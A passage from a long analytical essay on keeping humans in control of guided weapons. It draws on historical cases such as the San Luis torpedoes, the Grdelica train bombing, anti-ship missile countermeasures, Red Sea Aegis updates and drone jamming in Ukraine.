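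The crew might not have prevented it. They were working by sonar alone, without the periscope, and on 8 May they had fired a Mark 37 at a suspected submarine that later analysis suggested was a swarm of krill. They had just heard what they took for an enemy torpedo behind them, so they had little time for doubt. On 11 May they broke off a second shot because of another suspected torpedo, which turned out to be the noise of water flooding one of their own tubes. According to Harper, however, they broke it off because the remaining frigate had moved out of range. People with better sensors than the torpedo's still have to interpret what they hear, which is harder when they are afraid.

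The link had been unreliable before the war. Of eight SST-4s that the Argentine navy test-fired between May 1980 and March 1982, six lost their wires, one disappeared and one worked. Another submarine, the *Salta*, tried to fire four more during the war. Two never left the tube, and the crew lost contact with the other two. A crew could also lose control while the wire was intact, because the computer could freeze when it received slightly faulty data from the torpedo.

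Even if the wire had stayed intact, the torpedoes might not have sunk a ship. Harper cites evidence that the crew had not prepared them properly, so they could never have exploded. The manufacturer also found cracks in a torpedo's hull and an unreliable fuse. The *San Luis* case is good evidence that links fail in war, but it does little to show how much a working link would have helped.

British crews didn't trust their guidance wires either. Jonathan Powis, navigator of the nuclear submarine *Conqueror*, recalled that more than two-thirds of firings of Britain's wire-guided torpedo, the Tigerfish, had ended with a broken wire. This was a nuisance in exercises, but with a live warhead the crew feared an uncontrolled torpedo close to their own submarine. When *Conqueror* attacked the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, its captain chose the Mark 8, an unguided torpedo with origins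 in the 1920s. He fired three in a fan from 1,400 yards, and the first hit after 57 seconds. The cruiser's crew did not know they were under attack, so nobody needed to correct the torpedoes' course. But the submarine had to come close and raise its periscope to get such a simple shot, and the captain had planned to use the Tigerfish if the cruiser's escorts kept him away.

### Bombs and missiles with a camera

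Some bombs and missiles carry a camera in the nose and send its picture to an aircraft by radio. The operator watches a screen, keeps a marker on the part of the target the weapon should hit, and can move the marker as the view improves. The operator can also steer the weapon away until shortly before impact. An operator attacking a bridge can see what is on it that day, which a map or an old photograph can't show.

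The operator sees the target best at the end of the weapon's approach, when little time remains to act. From far away, a vehicle may be a few dots on the screen, and by the time the operator can see what it is, the weapon may be seconds from impact.

Armed forces also buy *fire-and-forget* weapons, which need no further orders after launch. An aircraft that has fired one can turn away, and its crew can watch for enemy missiles or attack something else. There is also no radio link for the enemy to jam. But the crew cannot act on anything it learns during the flight. A weapon that flies to a set of coordinates will hit whatever is there, even if the crew notices a problem a full minute before impact.

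### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in the Kosovo war, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia with two guided bombs. Both hit a passenger train. The fullest account is a committee's report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The committee reported at least ten dead and 15 injured. The Irish Times' *NATO accused of subterfuge* gives at least 14 deaths, and Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serbian forces in Kosovo, and the committee accepted it as a legitimate target.

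General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, explained the attack the next day. The aircraft had launched the first bomb from many miles away, and the pilot could see the bridge only on a screen about five inches across. He concentrated on the point he wanted to hit until, "with less than a second to go", he saw movement, which was the train. Clark said the pilot could no longer steer the bomb away by then. The bomb cut one of the train's five carriages in half.

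(The committee called the bombs laser-guided, but John Hamre, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, described a camera-guided weapon, which fits Clark's account better.)

NATO's own video helped to undermine the claim of "less than a second". Clark had shown it at the press conference, and months later the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that it had run at three times normal speed. At that speed, eight seconds of warning would look like less than three. CBS News pointed out that this made Clark's explanation look better than it was. A Pentagon spokesman said that the change in speed was unintentional and happened when the cockpit film was converted. In Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, NATO's spokesman Jamie Shea gives another reason, that analysts had so much tape to review that they watched it speeded up.

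Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the attack, argued that the operator had much more time than NATO claimed. He thought the aircraft was a two-seat F-15E and that the weapons officer controlling the bomb had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee rejected the accusation because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout, apart from a shift of a couple of feet near the end, and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight. It wrote that even if Wenz was right about the time available, the operator probably had "less than 7 or 8 seconds".

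Eight seconds is less than the ten seconds allowed for a decision in the loop-time model. It might be enough for someone who was expecting a train and had already decided what to do, but this operator was looking for a bridge. A train travelling at 90 km/h would cover 200 metres in eight seconds, four times the estimated length of the bridge, so it could have been outside a narrow picture shortly before. The committee also noted that the crew was flying a fast aircraft and probably watching for threats at the same time.

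The radio delay hardly mattered, since a signal crosses even 100 km in a third of a millisecond. No enemy jammed the link or released a decoy. A person controlled the bomb until almost the end but noticed the train too late to save it. A controller ten light-seconds away would have lost another 20 seconds and had no chance of saving the train.

### The second bomb

The bridge was still standing after the first hit. The crew flew round again and aimed at the end opposite the one where the train had entered. But the impact had pushed the train along the bridge, and the second bomb struck it too. According to Clark, smoke and cloud covered the bridge by then, and the pilot recognised the train only at the last instant.

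Accounts differ on the time between the two strikes. The Australian Civil-Military Centre's training case *Grdelica train bombing* (2024) places the second strike "momentarily after" the first, while Jungle World's *Keine Fragen mehr* (2000) puts them a few minutes apart. A few minutes is more likely, since the aircraft had to circle back.

That would have been enough time for a different decision. Amnesty's criticism, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its legal casebook, focuses on this point. The pilot knew that the train was on the bridge, even if smoke hid its exact position, and Amnesty argues that he should have called off the attack. It also suggests that NATO could have waited for the train to cross before launching the first bomb.

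The committee was divided over whether the second attack showed recklessness, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee did not interview the people who ordered or carried out the bombing. Its members therefore had little evidence of what the operator knew beyond NATO's statements, the video and Wenz's analysis.

The second bomb is more troubling than the first for the case for human control. People are supposed to have time to think between attacks, and within minutes this crew saw that their plan had failed and found a new aiming point. But they did so to finish the job, and if Clark's account is right, they regarded the train as an obstacle to work around. Giving people time to think doesn't help if nobody has told them, or they don't ask themselves, when other concerns should override the purpose of the attack.

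Seeing the target directly would not necessarily have helped. Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed a convoy of refugees near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing around 70 people. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but looked military to the naked eye from the aircraft's height. According to the committee's reconstruction, someone questioned whether the convoy was military at about 12:40, and an order to suspend attacks until the crews could verify the target followed at about 13:00. When a doubt has to go up a chain of command, 20 minutes is a more realistic delay than ten seconds.

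### Drones flown through a satellite

Large drones such as the American MQ-9 can fly far beyond the range of a ground station's radio because a satellite relays video to the pilot and commands to the aircraft. Each signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to geostationary orbit and back down, so even if the pilot reacts instantly, the response reaches the aircraft at least 0.48 seconds after the event that prompted it. Video processing and ground relays add to the delay.

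Zhang and colleagues' driving tests showed that a half-second delay is long enough to make steering difficult. A drone landing at 50 metres a second travels 24 metres in 0.48 seconds, and if a gust tips it just above the runway, the pilot's correction may come after it has hit the ground. The pilot can't make one move and wait to see its effect before making the next. One solution is to have a second crew at the airfield take off and land over a direct radio link. Another is to let the aircraft land itself, since its own instruments detect the gust at once.

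For most of a flight, though, a half-second delay makes little difference. The autopilot can hold the course while the crew watches a road or a building, perhaps for hours, and decides whether anything there is a target. The commenter in the 2011 thread who cited drones as proof that human pilots add something was therefore partly right, since pilots can add judgement over a slow link as long as a person or system closer to the aircraft handles the fast movements. A drone can also circle while its crew decides, an option that a missile's controllers lack.

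### What it costs to keep a person in charge

A control link can make the launcher safer or more exposed, depending on how well it works. The crew at Grdelica could attack from many miles away because it could guide the bomb after release, but it had to watch a screen while flying over hostile territory. *Conqueror* had to come within 1,400 yards because its crew didn't trust the wires of its longer-range torpedoes.

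A weapon that depends on a link needs a preset response to losing it. If a Mark 48 torpedo loses its link, it homes by itself. That suits an attack on a warship in open water, but it would be dangerous in a busy shipping lane, where an operator might be the only safeguard against hitting a ferry. The weapon could instead be set to abort automatically, but an enemy could then stop it by breaking the link.

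The number of weapons may be the hardest limit on human control in battles on the scale Memphet'ran imagines. When the *San Luis*'s computer failed, its crew could guide only one torpedo at a time instead of three. If one controller needs ten seconds to assess each of 100 missiles, one round of corrections takes almost 17 minutes, two-thirds of the 25-minute flight in the ten-light-second example. More controllers would help, as would software that picks out the few missiles in trouble, though the software might not notice that a decoy had fooled a missile.

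The number of weapons that can be fired at once can still be limited even when they need no operator. After the war, critics asked Fernando Azcueta, the captain of the *San Luis*, why he had fired a single SST-4 at the frigates instead of several self-guided Mark 37s. He answered that acoustic torpedoes fired in a salvo would interfere with one another, that the frigates were moving at or above the highest speed the Mark 37 could handle, and that he could still change an SST-4's course after firing. The SST-4's guidance wire failed within minutes, which he could not have foreseen.

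Decisions that apply to a whole group take less of a controller's time per missile. Deciding to spare a particular ship or call off the attack takes no longer for 100 missiles than for one, and the controller can send the order to all of them at once.

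## Missiles against warships: the combat record of countermeasures

In the 2011 thread, a defender of human crews said that countermeasures routinely defeat guided missiles. Missile attacks on ships are a good test of this claim, because navies have been firing missiles at each other since 1967 and the results have been counted. Torpedo crews and bomb operators adapt to hit their targets, but in missile attacks on ships, most of the adapting came from the crews under attack and the engineers who supported them.

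### Twenty-five incidents

*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, covers 25 incidents between 1967 and 1992, all near a coast. Schulte sorted the targets into three classes. Defenceless targets, mostly merchant ships, had no means of stopping or deceiving a missile. "Defendable" targets had the means but didn't use them, because of surprise, inattention or a fault. Defended targets used their defences against the missile.

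| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Able to defend itself, but did not | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% |

(The half is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat.)

About three in four missiles failed against a ship that defended itself. Schulte could confirm only one missile shot down by defenders, in 1991, when the British destroyer *Gloucester* destroyed an Iraqi missile aimed at an American battleship. Jamming, decoys and evasive movement therefore probably caused most of these failures. Schulte lists six incidents in which an alert crew used such measures, and every missile in those incidents missed its intended target.

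The totals depend heavily on two wars. Of the 121 missiles fired at defended ships, 97 were fired in the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and 47 of those were Soviet-made Styx missiles that all missed. Excluding those Styx missiles raises the hit rate on defended ships from 26% to 43%. The figure for defenceless ships depends just as much on the Iran-Iraq war, in which 52 of 53 Exocet missiles hit tankers and freighters. Those data stop at 1984.

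Schulte also saw a trend in favour of the missile, because in the later part of the record 9 of the 20 missiles fired at defended ships scored hits. But five of those nine were American missiles that struck one Iranian patrol boat, the *Joshan*. Without those five, the later hit rate is 27%, almost the same as the overall figure. Six missiles also appear twice in the tables, as misses against their intended targets and as hits on merchant ships nearby.

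A miss doesn't prove that a countermeasure worked. Almost a third of the missiles missed ships whose crews did nothing to stop them. One American missile missed the *Joshan* because too little of the boat stood above the water for the missile's radar to find. The same doubt applies to a later attack on the American destroyer *Mason* off Yemen. According to Air University's *USS Mason Responds to Missile Threat Off Yemen's Coast*, the crew used countermeasures and the missile did not reach the ship, but the Pentagon did not say in its statement that the countermeasures were the reason.

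Some countermeasures deceived people, so human judgement before launch did not protect against them. In 1986, American forces fired six missiles at Libyan targets and hit with three. Schulte attributes the misses to "phantom targets" that the Libyans used to make the Americans waste missiles.

Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer, also gives hit rates of 68% and 26% in an essay on Station HYPO, crediting them to the naval tactician Wayne Hughes. This is not independent confirmation, because Hughes supervised Schulte's thesis. The Navy League argues that these small-ship engagements profoundly affected later thinking about ship defence. The Center for Maritime Strategy points out that most of the weapons dated from the 1950s to the 1970s, and that no two navies of equal strength fought each other.

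Comparing crews that used their defences with crews that did not is more convincing than any single percentage. Carrying defensive equipment does not by itself protect a ship. A missile hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* in 2006, even though, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), ships of its class carried more chaff and decoys for their size than any other warship.

### From the *Eilat* to Latakia

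On 21 October 1967, two Egyptian boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, about 13 miles off Port Said, according to Kojukharov (2005). Schulte records three hits, 47 dead and 91 wounded in a crew of 250. It was the first attack of its kind, and the crew was too surprised to use the ship's guns. Israeli intelligence had known about the missiles in Port Said but had not told the captain.

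The Israeli navy asked one of its electronics officers, Herut Tsemach, to find a defence against the Styx missile. He had no Styx to examine, so he tried to imagine what his Soviet counterpart would have put inside it, as The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* describes. He proposed equipment that would measure the missile's radar signal and send back similar signals to drown or deceive the radar. As a backup he recommended chaff, strips of aluminium that confuse radar. Tsemach had to guess how the missile worked, whereas the programs that beat KataGo at Go could consult a copy of their opponent as often as they liked. According to Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats out of France* (2020), only combat could show whether he had guessed right.

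The navy was also changing its ships, and had started before the *Eilat* sank. CIMSEC's *Orit* explains that the navy replaced large gun-armed ships with small, fast missile boats. The boats' Gabriel missile had a range of about 12 nautical miles, against 25 for the Styx. An Israeli crew would have to survive the enemy's first salvo and then cross about 13 nautical miles to fire back, which takes about 26 minutes at 30 knots.

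Israel's countermeasures were tested off the Syrian port of Latakia on the first night of the 1973 war, when four Israeli missile boats met three Syrian ones. The whole Israeli flotilla had trained together for the first time that week. The Syrians fired first. At the speed Schulte gives, a Styx missile takes about two and a half minutes to fly its full range. The Israelis planned to use their countermeasures as the missiles drew near and "hope for the best", as the Jewish Virtual Library puts it. The missiles flew overhead or dived into the sea, and the Israelis then closed in. Schulte counts no hits from the eight Styx missiles the Syrians fired and six hits from the Israelis' 11 Gabriels.

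None of the 47 Styx missiles in Schulte's count for the whole war hit its target. If each had had a 6% chance of hitting, all 47 would have missed only about one time in 18, so the true chance was probably lower. A fault in the missile's design did not cause the misses, since eight of nine had hit ships or shore targets in the India-Pakistan war two years earlier.

But the countermeasures may not deserve all the credit, because the targets had also become smaller. According to Schulte, the Styx was not designed to attack such small, agile boats. The Egyptians had fired four at the *Orit*, an Israeli fishing boat about a third the size of a missile boat. None hit, though the near miss mentioned above sank it. It is hard to separate the effect of Tsemach's electronics from that of the smaller boats, both of which took years to develop.

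The Syrians adapted faster, and four days after the first battle their boats sheltered behind merchant ships and came out only to fire. Two of the eight Gabriels the Israelis launched that night hit merchant ships, and the next night two more hit and sank a Russian merchant ship. An operator had to keep each Gabriel on target by radar, according to Weapons and Warfare, so having a person steer the missile did not prevent these hits. The Syrians still lost four missile boats in the two battles and hit nothing with 15 Styx missiles.

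### The *Atlantic Conveyor*

Crews in the 1982 Falklands War learned that a missile can still do damage after a ship has deceived it. Three weeks before the best-known example of this, the destroyers *Coventry* and *Glasgow* detected signs of an Argentine attack and fired chaff, but their sister ship *Sheffield* detected nothing and was hit, according to HMS Coventry D118's *Our War*.

On 25 May, two Argentine aircraft each launched an Exocet at the British carrier group. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, the force had a brief warning and took countermeasures. In Schulte's account, the frigate *Ambuscade* saw the launches and fired chaff, which drew both missiles away from the frigate. They flew on and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship that the British had converted to carry aircraft. Twelve people died and the ship later sank.

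A defence minister told Parliament that the missiles had failed to find a warship and had locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). According to a private history site, *Atlantic Conveyor*, the missiles apparently rejected the false target as they passed *Ambuscade* and searched for a new one. The carrier *Hermes* was ahead of them, bow-on and coming out of its own chaff. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning on to a course it had been ordered to steer, which left it almost side-on, so it would have looked like the larger target. If this account is right, a routine order made the ship more conspicuous just as the missiles were searching.

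The second search is a very simple case of adaptation in flight. The missiles needed no outside signal that *Ambuscade*'s chaff was not a ship, because their designers had given them a rule for what to do without a target. The rule could not distinguish an aircraft carrier from a merchant ship. An Argentine controller with a clear picture might have done so, and would presumably have chosen the carrier.

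The countermeasures protected *Ambuscade* but not the group as a whole. Schulte's tables list the two Exocets both as misses against *Ambuscade* and as hits on the *Atlantic Conveyor*. In Memphet'ran's space battles, a missile that lost one ship would be less likely to come across another if the ships flew thousands of kilometres apart.

### How much of a ship's defence is automatic

An Exocet covers 20 nautical miles in about two minutes. According to Hilger, the Russian Kalibr, which accelerates before impact, takes 45 seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds to decide would use 8% of the Exocet's flight time and 22% of the Kalibr's. Hilger concludes that crews cannot keep up and that navies need more automation, partly because crews have sometimes failed to fire at all.

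Warships already use several degrees of automation. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, detects targets by radar and combines data from different sensors into a single track for each target. An operator still selects the weapon, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, although the system reduces the whole process to seconds.

Aegis operators can also set rules in advance, which the navy calls doctrine statements, for what the system does automatically when a target meets certain conditions. A crew expecting an attack might allow more automatic action than a crew sailing among civilian traffic. The weakness of this kind of supervisory control is that an object the crew did not mean to target may meet the conditions.

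*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a US Navy training text, explains that another American system, the Ship Self-Defense System, can recommend an engagement to its operators. In automatic mode, the system itself fires weapons, jams the missile's radar or launches decoys. The crew chooses the mode beforehand, so they may make the important decision long before a missile arrives.

The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun for targets that have got past a ship's other defenses. It can fire without human permission or input, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. A missile as fast as an Exocet covers the last nautical mile in about six seconds. In that time, a sailor watching the gun could perhaps stop it, but could hardly check the target first.

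In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US military's joint missile defence command, said he wanted future systems to identify a threat and choose the right interceptor themselves. That would extend automation from the last few seconds of an attack to decisions that crews now make earlier. It would also save expensive missiles if the software chose well.

### Attacks in the Red Sea

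The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper counted 140 attacks on merchant ships and 170 on American warships over 15 months, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). The weapons included anti-ship ballistic missiles, which Cooper said nobody had used before.

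TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that the US Navy fired 220 missiles and 160 shells. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives the same totals but adds that they were fired in 380 separate engagements. Since 220 and 160 add up to 380, that figure may be the number of rounds rather than the number of engagements. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who released the figures, said the navy fired about two rounds for each incoming missile.

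These figures cover weapons that ships shot down, so they provide little evidence about countermeasures in the strict sense. TWZ mentions that ships also used electronic countermeasures against drones, but not how often they worked. The record is also one-sided. After a "complex attack" in September 2024, the Pentagon said that the Houthis had not hit any American ship, according to Military Times' *All the Houthi-US Navy incidents in the Middle East* (2024). USNI News' *Timeline* (2024) includes other attacks on American forces that the Houthis claimed but US Central Command did not acknowledge.

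CBS News reported in February 2024 that crews often had only seconds to decide whether to fire and which weapon to use. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of the destroyer *Carney* had to work out within seconds whether a missile was coming towards them, though one of their engagements lasted ten hours.

The closest reported call came on 30 January 2024. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, and that this was the first time a ship had used the gun in the campaign. Destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At an Exocet's speed, a missile would take at least 40 seconds to reach the ship from that distance, but only six seconds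 from a mile away.

Nobody has explained publicly why the missile got so close. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) quotes an official as saying that it was not a sign of more sophisticated attacks. It was at least the second time a Houthi weapon had come within gun range of a coalition warship. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* reports that the British destroyer *Diamond* had faced one three weeks earlier.

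### From a recorded attack to a new setting

In October 2023 the *Carney* shot down three cruise missiles, and the US Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships in the region. According to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024), after each engagement the crew sent its account and recordings from the radars and combat system. Navy analysts, a university laboratory and Lockheed Martin searched the data for new enemy behaviour and better settings.

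Some of the advice was ordinary. The centre helped crews adjust their radar for Red Sea air conditions, which make it difficult to use. Analysts also suggested concentrating on the speeds typical of Houthi weapons instead of those of Chinese or Russian missiles. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the centre, considered the existing tactics solid and the changes mostly "in the margins".

McLane said that the first engagement took about 40 days to analyse, and that by January 2025 an analysis took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. A generation earlier, crews mailed tapes to the analysts and waited months. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the navy used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days.

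Software fixes to Aegis took longer than new settings. They reached the fleet in two weeks to three months, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, US Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks*. The *Abraham Lincoln* carrier group tested some of them before the navy sent them to ships already in the Middle East. Ships preparing to deploy also trained with a regularly updated "Red Sea Syllabus".

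The destroyer *Stockdale* received help even sooner. Cooper said analysts in San Diego helped its crew change radar settings and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack in November 2024. Nobody has published evidence that the ship would have fared worse without this help. Most of these accounts come from officers describing their own programme, often at naval conferences.

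The Houthis also adapted, starting with simple drones and refining their tactics over time, as Fabey reports in *US Navy officials note Houthi ability to adapt tactics*. ACLED's *Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) describes the deal that ended the American campaign against them on 6 May 2025. Both sides could still have adapted further when it ended.

### Seconds, days and years

Crews under missile attack mostly used responses prepared in advance. When the *Joshan* fired a missile at an American squadron in 1988, the crews of three ships and a helicopter saw the launch and immediately released chaff, and the missile passed alongside one of the ships. Schulte describes no case in which a crew invented a countermeasure during an attack. Prepared ships often defeat missiles, but those successes are poor evidence that crews can improvise while a missile is in flight.

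People did adapt between attacks. The Syrians took four days to start hiding behind merchant ships, and Red Sea crews changed their settings within hours or days. Much of the crews' help came from far away, including from San Diego, more than 14,000 km from the Red Sea. A 20-second delay would not have mattered in practice to an exchange that lasted six hours. Even advisers on Mars, with a round-trip signal delay of up to 44 minutes, could have answered eight successive questions in that time. Sending the recordings might be harder, because McLane spoke of terabytes of data.

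The largest changes came between versions of a system. Israel had worked on its missile boats for about a decade before they fought at Latakia, according to Weapons and Warfare. The US Navy could send out a limited Aegis fix in two weeks, but such a fix changed a system that already worked, so engineers might need longer to counter a new missile.

This remote help depends on a working link. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Defense One that a good captain has to know in advance what to do when the technology fails. If a ship loses contact with San Diego, it still has its crew and its last settings, but a drone cut off from its pilot may have only its software.

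## Drones under jamming in Ukraine and the Black Sea

Russian forces attack Ukrainian drone pilots' control links every day. Most of these pilots fly small *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that send video to the pilot's goggles and explode on impact. The pilot may be 10 km away, which delays the radio signal by only about a thirty-thousandth of a second. But when a Russian jammer comes on, the pilot loses the video and the drone stops receiving commands.

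### A jammed link compared with a slow one

In the last moments of an attack, jamming can affect a drone pilot like an endless communication delay. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS that drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres a second (a round figure, used in this section for all FPV drones) would cross 300 metres in 12 seconds, and its pilot could not control it during that time.

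A faster weapon travels farther without correction during a signal delay, but a portable jammer covers a fixed distance, so a faster drone crosses the jammed area sooner.

A jammed link can also recover, whereas a delay caused by the speed of light can't be removed. Some drones hold their course until they leave the jammed area, and the pilot then takes over again. The side that switches on a jammer may have to ground its own drones. Ukrainian forces have sometimes attacked known jammers with drones before firing guided rockets.

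Jamming is worse than a long delay in one respect, because a pilot whose screen goes blank may never learn what happened unless another drone was watching. A controller ten light-seconds away always gets the picture ten seconds late, but can plan for that and will eventually see which decoy fooled the missile.

CSIS also lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties FPV pilots face. Nearly all of that delay must come from equipment and relays. Delays that long can hardly be normal, because the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were already struggling at 0.4 seconds, and a drone moves 75 metres in three seconds.

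### How often piloted drones hit

Front-line operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very good pilots manage only 30 to 50%. These are the operators' estimates, which CSIS did not check against a count of sorties.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a pilot's own count of results from six months on an attack drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The drone reached the right target and exploded in 43% of sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

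Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the sorties. Another 3% failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3% because of interference from another drone. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but did not explode.

If the drones lost to Russian jamming had otherwise done as well as the rest, the team would have succeeded in about 62% of its sorties instead of 43%. Jamming was therefore its biggest single problem, but far from its only one. The 31% of sorties lost to jamming also excludes flights that the team never attempted because it expected interference. The vast majority of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, so the 43% success rate may be a poor guide to how the drones would do against a moving vehicle.

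A Russian unit claimed a far higher failure rate. It told the newspaper *Izvestia* that nine in ten Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut did not reach their targets, partly because of distance and terrain, according to the EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit's job was to stop drones, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But the claim is not absurd, because the implied 10% success rate is close to what Ukrainian operators told CSIS.

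Despite failing this often, drones caused 70 to 80% of both sides' casualties in 2025, according to estimates cited by Kasapoğlu in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute. An FPV sortie costs about $500 in materials, by Jajcay's estimate, and Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. A warship carrying a few dozen missiles could not accept the same failure rate.

### Satellite-guided weapons with no pilot

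GPS-guided shells and bombs need no pilot after launch, so they have no control link to jam. They still depend on GPS signals, which Russia jammed.

The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that put its hit rate at more than 50% in early 2023 and less than 10% several months later. The second figure is uncertain because, according to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and observers did not see where many of them landed. Kyiv Post gives a worst case of one hit in 19, citing an unnamed source who spoke to The New York Times. In the New York Times report, reprinted by The Japan Times (2024), two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using the weapons concerned.

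Jamming may not explain the whole decline. The Washington Post adds that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and that nobody knew why.

JDAM bombs, which are dropped from aircraft, also became less accurate. *Jamming JDAM*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, reports that leaked American documents pointed to Russian jamming. Ukrainian assessments describe misses of 20 metres to about 1.2 km. More than 60% of the bombs still hit their targets for much of 2023, partly because the manufacturer improved the guidance.

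Ukrainian officials disagreed about how badly Russian jamming affected the rockets fired by American HIMARS launchers. One called the rockets "completely ineffective" after Russia deployed its jammers. Another complained of a ten-metre error, enough to make a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge land in the river. Both may have been right about their own targets, because a ten-metre error matters less against an ammunition depot.

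Weapons with a second way of finding their position did better. Officials said that Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it also compares the ground below with a stored map. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 bombs that aircraft dropped hit their targets. According to the assessments, this was because the bomb's small size makes it harder to detect and shoot down, though that would not explain why jamming had so little effect. A ground-launched version of the bomb did badly.

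Removing human control does not by itself protect a weapon from jamming. The jammed shells were already flying without human help, and they could not detect the interference and switch to another method.

### Changing frequencies

The simplest response to a jammer is to move the radio link to frequencies the jammer doesn't cover. A radio can also hop between frequencies many times during a flight, so the enemy has to jam a wider band.

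This costs money, and suitable frequencies are scarce. When Jajcay served, most FPV drones used cheap analogue radios, and frequency hopping was still rare. Up to a dozen teams could compete for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies because the US military's requirements dated from the early 2010s, when US opponents did little jamming. The drone did poorly in Ukraine and damaged the company's reputation there. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

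Relays offer a related solution. In CSIS's *Air and Space Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025), Austin Gray, who worked in a Ukrainian drone factory, argues that an enemy who can jam two routes may not manage five, and that the defender can always add a sixth. Gray also says that missiles still hit "most of the time" despite all the jamming. That fits the figures for JDAM bombs but not those for Excalibur shells or ordinary FPV drones. (He has since co-founded a company that builds autonomous ships.)

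Extra relays help against jamming, but each one adds a little delay. In the ten-light-second example, they would not shorten the 20-second round trip.

### Fibre-optic cable

Some drones now unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, as torpedoes have done with guidance wires for decades. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and teams no longer have to share frequencies. The drone doesn't need a transmitter that uses a lot of power, so its battery lasts longer and it can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle.

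The cable creates other problems. If it catches on an obstacle, the pilot may lose control. The drone can't easily circle a target or turn back, because it might tangle its own cable. Jajcay, who had not flown a cabled drone himself, reported that a model with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled drone and was in short supply. Several operators he spoke to resisted using cabled drones.

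Both armies use these drones anyway. Kasapoğlu lists them among the weapons Russia was using by mid-2025 to attack Ukrainian jammers, radars and drone pilots. Armies evidently accept a clumsier weapon to keep a person in control, just as the US Navy accepted a slower torpedo. But a 10 km cable solves only the jamming problem, not the delay. A cable to a missile a light-second away would be 300,000 km long, and signals would take longer to travel through it than by radio, because light moves more slowly in glass than in empty space.

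### An automatic final approach

With *automatic final approach*, a pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it. The pilot can make small adjustments while the link works, but the drone continues its approach even if the link fails.

When pilots without such software expect to lose the signal near the ground, they climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carries it there, which is much less accurate.

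CSIS reports that software can typically lock on to a target from about 1 km away in combat, well outside the range of a portable jammer. An FPV drone would need about 40 seconds to fly that distance. If only the last 300 metres are jammed, the pilot can watch and intervene for the first 28 seconds but not for the last 12. The pilot is therefore in the loop until lock-on, on the loop until the jamming starts, and out of the loop after that.

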